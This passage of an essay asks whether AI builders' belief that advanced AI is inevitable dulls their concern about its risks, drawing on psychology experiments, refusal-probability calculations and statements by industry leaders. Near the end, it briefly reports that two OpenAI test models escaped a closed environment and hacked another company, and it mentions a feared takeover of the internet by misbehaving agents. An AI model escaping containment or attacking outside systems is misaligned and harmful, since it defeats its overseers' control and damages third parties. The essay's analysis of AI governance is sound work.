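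However, the losing team's supporters ended up no more pessimistic about it than the winning team's supporters were. They had overrated their team at first, and an 11-point defeat is good evidence that a team is weaker than its fans thought. The most confident fans would have had the most to learn, and would probably have been the most disappointed. Learning would be a harder explanation to defend if the losing team's supporters had ended up thinking the defeat was more certain than neutral spectators did, but the study had no neutral spectators.

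People who helped cause a bad outcome may prefer to say they couldn't have foreseen it, rather than that it was inevitable. Someone can think an outcome was inevitable without thinking anyone could have foreseen it. Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003) predicted in *I couldn't have seen it coming* that people who suffer a bad outcome would judge it less foreseeable than others would. Blank and Peters, in *Controllability and hindsight components*, discuss the possibility that people do this when they had some control over the outcome, because seeing it as unforeseeable reduces their responsibility and blame.

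After a leak, the welder might say that nobody could have known about the faulty valve. An AI builder who had publicly warned of a danger could hardly use that defense afterward, so it would be more convenient to say that the harm was going to happen anyway.

All of this concerns outcomes that people already know. Falk and colleagues came closer to testing whether people convince themselves that they are powerless while they are doing harm. They asked 87 observers, who had not taken part in the charity experiment, to estimate the chance that seven group members would all refuse the money. Participants who wanted an excuse should have given lower estimates than the observers. The participants' estimates were slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance (p = .59), and nearly everyone's estimate was well above the true figure of 0.22 percent.

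This counts against the idea that people adopt the belief because it excuses them, at least when they have only 10 euros at stake. The groups were too small to rule out a modest bias. Participants could also earn 2 euros by correctly guessing how many others would be selfish, which may have kept their guesses honest, whereas nobody pays AI builders to estimate accurately what their rivals would do without them.

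### How often one refusal prevents the outcome

Even a convenient belief can be true. Suppose a developer could build a dangerous system, and n other developers could build it too. If each of the others would do so with independent probability q, his refusal prevents the system only if all of them also hold back. The probability of that is

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Other developers | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 60% |
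|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.01% |

If a developer refuses to build a system and five rivals each independently have a 10 percent chance of building it, there is a 59 percent chance that nobody will, so a developer who says "someone else will" is probably wrong. If each rival has a 60 percent chance, the chance that nobody builds it falls to 1 percent, and the developer is almost certainly right.

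The rivals' decisions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose he thinks the system is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that each rival has a 90 percent chance of building it if it is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. With five rivals, refusing works 59 percent of the time if the system is hard to build and almost never if it is easy, so the overall chance that refusing works is about 30 percent. Putting the average q of 50 percent into the formula gives only 3 percent. When the same facts affect all the rivals, using an average value of q makes refusal look more futile than it is.

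Even a 1 percent chance of making a difference can justify refusing. By the rule that Falk and colleagues used for the mice, the developer should refuse if he thinks the harm from the system would be more than about 98 times his benefit from building it. If the system has only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the harm from the catastrophe would have to be about 2,000 times his benefit. Someone who thinks it could kill millions of people should easily judge it to be that bad.

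The formula describes companies better than it describes employees. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, a hundred other qualified people may want it, so she has almost no chance of preventing the system from being built. She can still affect when the company finishes the system and how well it works.

### What the calculation leaves out

A refusal that doesn't prevent a system may still delay it. Suppose the system has a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and safety researchers could reduce this to 9 percent with another six months. If a developer has five rivals who each have an independent 60 percent chance of building the system, his refusal has only about a 1 percent chance of preventing it, which lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. His refusal could also delay the system by six months, which would lower the risk by almost a full percentage point, but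 only if the researchers used the time.

How carefully the developer works also matters. In 2016, when members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Boris Johnson replied that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with fewer scruples. A careful AI developer could argue the same way. If his system would have a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a rival's 10 percent, refusing to build it would raise the overall risk from 5 percent to about 9.9 percent. If his numbers are right, he has a good reason to build the system.

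This argument holds only if he is more careful than whoever would take his place. If six developers each believe they are the most careful, at least five of them are wrong. The argument also assumes that his system would replace a rival's. If the rivals would release theirs anyway, his adds to the danger, as in the earlier example of the executive with four competitors.

The formula also treats the rivals' plans as fixed, although people respond to what others do. Falk and colleagues ran another version of the charity experiment in which people chose one at a time and knew what earlier members of their group had done. Once someone had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who came later took the money too. The published figures imply that another 57 people knew everyone before them had refused. Of these, 15 (26 percent) took the money, compared with 58.3 percent when everyone chose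 at once.

The first person refused in 17 of the 30 groups, and the donation survived in two of those, or about 12 percent. The formula gives 0.22 percent when we use the 58.3 percent rate from the simultaneous groups. Two cases are very few, and people near the end of the line could also have more hope that refusing would work, because fewer people after them could still undo it. But the comparison suggests that a refusal can work much better when others can see it. Refusing could also backfire in business, because a company that drops out leaves its rivals more customers to compete for.

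Each developer's plans may also depend on what he expects the others to do. Falk and colleagues estimated how much people cared about the mice and used those estimates to predict how groups of three would behave. The same people could settle into a pattern in which 14 percent took the money, or one in which 85.5 percent did. In the first pattern, a refusal would save the mice about three times in four, so most people would refuse. In the second, it would save them about one time in fifty, so few people would. In groups of eight, the model had only one solution, in which almost everyone who weighed the consequences took the money.

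This is a model's prediction, not an observation, but it shows how believing an outcome is inevitable could help bring it about. If only a few companies can build a system, each may go ahead mainly because it expects the others to.

People may also be responsible for harm they couldn't have prevented alone. Each member of a firing squad can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even without his shot. If that cleared one of them, it would clear them all, and nobody would be responsible for a death they had caused together.

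Some people in the experiments seemed to reject the excuse on grounds like these. Among participants who were certain they couldn't save the mice, 17.9 percent still refused the money. When people chose one at a time, eight refused 10 euros even though someone had already destroyed the donation. They may have misunderstood the rules. If only results matter, they gave up the money for nothing. But if everyone had refused regardless of what the others did, every group would have saved its donation.

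## Does belief in inevitability dull risk concern among AI builders?

An AI engineer may think, like the welder, that the system she is working on would soon exist with or without her. The argument that this belief makes her worry less than she should has four premises:

1. Many AI builders believe that advanced AI is inevitable.
2. This belief makes them see advanced AI more favorably, or makes caution seem pointless to them.
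3. As a result, they have less risk concern than they otherwise would.
4. The belief has this effect on top of the effects of money, status, the kind of person who takes the job, and sound reasoning about rivals.

All four premises have to be true for the argument to hold. Someone who gives each one a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴).

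### What AI builders call inevitable

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible. After leaving Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was talking about work he had already done, so the remark is only weak evidence that he thinks future systems are inevitable.

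Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been more explicit. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought AI's creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them not to.

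But while Amodei treated the arrival of advanced AI as settled, he treated its timing as slightly open and its effects as very open. In the same essay, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also thought democracies could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them chips, and use the lead to build AI more carefully.

His case for inevitability depends on what other companies and governments will decide. If each company goes ahead because it expects the others to, a belief in inevitability could be as self-fulfilling as a belief in doom.

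### Testimony to the Senate

The belief also came up when American legislators first discussed regulating AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She identified the inevitability of AI as one of three ideas that people from the technology industry often put forward and senators took up.

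William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of a possible pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

This is weaker evidence about AI builders than it looks, partly because Booker and Blumenthal are politicians. Dally said that anyone can already get published algorithms, which is true but doesn't mean that anyone has to build more powerful ones. Leach also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, though she acknowledges that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. She infers that view from his testimony that OpenAI could either give society time to adjust to its systems or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. She coded the testimony herself and gives examples rather than counts, and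 another reader might have put Altman in a different category.

The witnesses didn't all agree either. Two of them, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

People who oppose regulation also have a reason to call AI unstoppable whether or not they believe it. Leach notices that industry representatives called AI inevitable while also warning that heavy regulation could stall it. If a law could stall AI, then AI isn't inevitable. (They may have meant that an American law would only move the work abroad, which is a different claim.)

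### How many builders believe it?

Interviews suggest that people who work on AI disagree about whether to slow it down. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and another 27 in 2023, and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three main debates about AI, and the choice between slowing it down and speeding it up was central to one of them. People who were sure nobody could affect the pace of AI would have little reason to argue about it.

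Anthis and colleagues used the interviews to develop a theory, so their study can't show how common any belief is. They also found that people struggle to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society, which is the kind of difficulty the replacement excuse would relieve.

No one seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of AI builders on whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does. A good survey would need at least three questions: whether someone would build it if the respondent's company stopped, if every American company stopped, and if the American and Chinese governments agreed to prevent it. An engineer who answered yes to the first two and no to the third would think her own refusal was futile without believing that AI was inevitable.

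Companies can decide not to build particular systems. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed research and journalism on abandoned AI projects, collected cases from an incident database and surveyed practitioners. They found that organizations often drop AI systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as poor data, high costs and little support from managers. But if one hospital gives up on a scheduling tool, another can still build one, so these cases can't show that an entire technology is avoidable.

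Many AI builders probably think that refusing to work on AI themselves would change little. The evidence that they think nobody could stop or slow AI is much weaker.

### Would the belief make AI look better?

No published experiment seems to have varied how inevitable advanced AI appears and then measured concern about its risks, among AI builders or anyone else. The claim that belief in inevitability dulls this concern is therefore an inference from experiments on other subjects, including tuition, elections and driving laws.

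Those experiments are hard to apply to AI builders. Anticipatory rationalization is interesting mostly because of sweet lemons, the unwanted outcomes people come to like as they become more likely, but many builders wanted advanced AI long before they thought it was close. Amodei has written that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. According to the McGuires' postulate, a wanted outcome should also look better as it becomes more likely, but someone who already rates it 9 out of 10 can't come to like it much more.

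The effect was small in the replication of the nuclear power experiment, so even a large change in how much people like something might do little to change how dangerous they think it is.

Sour grapes may be more relevant. Builders who think a pause is impossible may come to think that it wouldn't have been worth having. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Sour grapes could lead someone to pair those two judgments.

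But some things really are both infeasible and undesirable, and Amodei gave reasons for thinking a pause would be bad. He didn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he thought people could build it safely. Amodei (2026) had also explained in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He argued that the systems of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Other researchers can judge whether he is right without knowing what led him to his view.

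The sour grapes explanation also predicts that if builders disliked slowing down partly because it seemed impossible, they should have come to like it more once it seemed more likely.

### More than a thousand employees ask for brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

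The letter is the best evidence against the idea that AI builders simply accept whatever is coming, because people who thought nobody could control the pace of AI would have no reason to ask for tools to control it. But the signatories also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that by default it is in the interest of companies and countries "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if that is bad for humanity. The signatories could therefore think that slowing down together was possible even if slowing down alone was hopeless.

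Signing the statement is a poor measure of how worried someone is. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, strongly supported the statement but pointed out that people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

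A count of signatures can't show what share of builders felt this way either. If the companies employed 30,000 people who work on AI, 1,171 would be about 4 percent of them. The rest might have been unconcerned, or they might have been worried but thought a statement would achieve nothing.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer may want her industry to slow down but keep quiet because she thinks few of her colleagues agree. Her silence then helps convince a colleague who feels the same way that a slowdown is hopeless. If most of the office is in this position, a slowdown looks impossible mainly because nobody has mentioned wanting one. A public list of names can quickly change that impression, even without new facts about the technology.

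Support for slowing down grew quickly after that. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, and *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes Altman as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. Altman replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

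The sour grapes explanation predicts this, but there is a simpler one. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company. Builders learned that AI was more dangerous than they had thought at about the same time they learned that many colleagues wanted to be able to slow it down. Nobody can separate the two effects by looking at what executives said afterward.

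### Alarm without a change of course

Several builders who called AI inevitable, or came close to it, are also among those warning about it most loudly. Hinton has warned repeatedly about the dangers of AI since leaving Google. In the Senate hearings, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". In his January essay, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but he also imagined a security official describing powerful AI as possibly the most serious national security threat ever.

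These examples show that people can believe AI is inevitable and still worry about its risks. The belief may still have reduced their worry, since Amodei might have been even more alarmed if he had thought people could stop AI.

Builders can also believe AI is inevitable and still find it frightening. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, Roman Yampolskiy, argued that people will never be able to guarantee control of a superintelligent system. He based this partly on a forecast that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, so he saw continued progress as a reason for alarm.

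Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. They make no claim about why either side argued as it did. Motivated reasoning could still play a part, because people would find it easiest to justify the conclusions they want when forecasts are uncertain.

In January, Amodei rated the danger of AI as very high but recommended fairly modest remedies, such as export controls on chips and limited regulation. If belief in inevitability affected him, it probably reduced the number of remedies he took seriously. He still favored some precautions, while running a company that builds AI.

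People can rule out a remedy and still be just as concerned about the risk. Suppose an executive thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A long slowdown would reduce this by 4 percentage points, but he thinks a campaign for one has only a 2 percent chance of succeeding, so the expected reduction from campaigning is 0.08 points. Chip controls would reduce the risk by only half a point, but a campaign for them has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, so the expected reduction is 0.2 points and he should campaign for them instead. If the chance of winning a slowdown later rises to 20 percent, the expected reduction from campaigning for it rises to 0.8 points and he should switch.

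In his speeches, he would dismiss a slowdown one year and demand one the next, though he would have been equally worried throughout.

Amodei's own change of mind was partly different, because he said that new evidence of danger had persuaded him. In September, he feared that a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His view of what was possible seems to have changed too. In January, he called a substantial slowdown untenable and thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. In September, he hoped that pacing would buy "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. That might double the wait, which would be a substantial slowdown. Even if his earlier belief dulled his concern, it didn't stop him from responding to evidence.

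### What the public expects and what it wants

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". Yet 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe, and only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

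Expecting an outcome doesn't make everyone accept it. If 50 percent expected fast development and 64 percent wanted a pause, at least 14 percent of the sample held both views (50 + 64 − 100).

However, the two totals don't show how many people both expected fast development and wanted a pause. If only 14 percent did both, then 28 percent of those who expected fast development wanted a pause, while everyone else in the sample did. That would be a very large difference in the direction the argument predicts. If 50 percent did both, then everyone who expected fast development wanted a pause, compared with 28 percent of the others. Either result fits the totals, so researchers would have to compare the answers person by person.

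Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Someone may expect careless development because she distrusts technology companies, and want a pause for the same reason. She may also think a different government could prevent careless development, which means she doesn't see it as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of AI and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it would be useful for a neutral pollster to repeat the survey. The respondents were also members of the public, who mostly don't have careers or savings that depend on AI.

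### Money and status

AI builders have other reasons to think well of their work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An employee who owns shares in such a company has a strong financial reason to believe its products are safe, whether or not she thinks they are inevitable.

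But money can also encourage people to express concern. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. The share price rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors evidently didn't panic, though the price had fallen the week before and one day's trading can't show what they thought of the delay. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people had read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share sale. If a warning can be good for business, public statements are an unreliable guide to how worried builders are in private.

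The delay is better evidence than the essays because it could set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to the earlier pace, the company would have to stop all such progress for six months of every year, which makes a six-week delay less impressive.

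An AI builder may find it more convenient to believe that AI is safe when handled carefully, and that he is careful, than to believe that AI is inevitable. If he holds the first belief, he doesn't need to believe that anyone else would have built it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that with the right choices, people could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

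### Who takes the job

People who think AI is both dangerous and avoidable are unlikely to build it. Surveys of AI builders therefore underrepresent this view, which can easily mislead readers.

In a hypothetical group of 400 engineers, 200 think advanced AI is inevitable and 200 think it is avoidable. Half of the engineers on each side are worried about it. Everyone accepts a job at an AI company except the 100 who are worried and think AI is avoidable.

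| | Worried, and takes the job | Not worried, and takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is inevitable | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Thinks AI is avoidable | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A survey at the companies would show that 100 of the 200 engineers who think AI is inevitable are worried, and none of the others are. Belief in inevitability would seem to make people more worried, even though it had no effect on anyone. If the belief did dull concern, and 20 of the 100 worried engineers calmed down after taking the job, the survey would still show 80 of the 200 believers worried and none of the others, so the effect would not be visible in the results.

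This may be why so many prominent builders seem to be alarmed by AI and to believe that others would build it anyway. Without that belief, they might have chosen other work.

Amodei's account of his own career fits this explanation. He writes that he worried early on about whether to work in AI. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI, and this eventually led him to help found Anthropic. If he remembers correctly, he adopted this belief before he had a company to defend. But the smokers in Ontario apparently revised their memories within weeks, and he was describing decisions from about ten years earlier.

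Companies also attract different people. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. A survey that found more concern about risk at Anthropic than at a rival would therefore be weak evidence of how working there affects people.

### When the reasoning about rivals is sound

Some builders may think that slowing down alone is futile because they have worked out what their rivals would do. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei and thinks AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

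But Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China, if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. So he accepts that rivals' plans matter. He and Amodei disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe and whether China would agree to a deal. Both are factual questions, and a builder could get either wrong without rationalizing.

One of Amodei's commitments doesn't fit the replacement excuse. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If a rival would take its place almost immediately, stopping would achieve very little. The commitment makes sense only if he thinks that helping to cause a disaster would be wrong even if he couldn't prevent it, or that other companies would stop too.

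### Does it depend on what seems settled?

A defender of the original argument could reply that it also applies to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. They argue about the pace of AI because they see it as still undecided, but they may have accepted AI's arrival because that seems settled. This would fit the evidence that people respond differently to certain outcomes than to merely likely ones.

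The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument much narrower. Builders could have come to accept the existence of advanced AI and still be very worried about how fast it comes and who controls it. Most of what people can do about the risks concerns those open questions.

Belief in inevitability may not dull concern even about outcomes that seem settled. Amodei wrote in January that "in the end AI will be able to do everything", and described his economic proposals as ways to buy time. Yet he kept warning governments that he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He is only one person, and his warnings may have been about the speed of the change rather than the outcome itself. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask builders which outcomes they consider settled before asking how much each one worries them.

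An experiment could test the original argument more directly. Researchers could recruit AI engineers and randomly assign half of them to read the best case that governments could detect a company or country breaking an agreement to slow down. The other half would read the best case that governments couldn't. Neither text would mention how dangerous AI is. All the engineers would then rate how dangerous a system that could automate AI research would be if someone built it, and how good a slowdown would be if governments agreed to one. They would also say how much of their own time they would give to campaigning for a slowdown.

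If the engineers who read that a slowdown was unenforceable rated the system as less dangerous, the belief would have dulled their concern. If they rated it as equally dangerous but a slowdown as less desirable, that would look like sour grapes. If the only difference was that they offered less of their time, they would have concluded that campaigning was unlikely to work. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 engineers, fewer than signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
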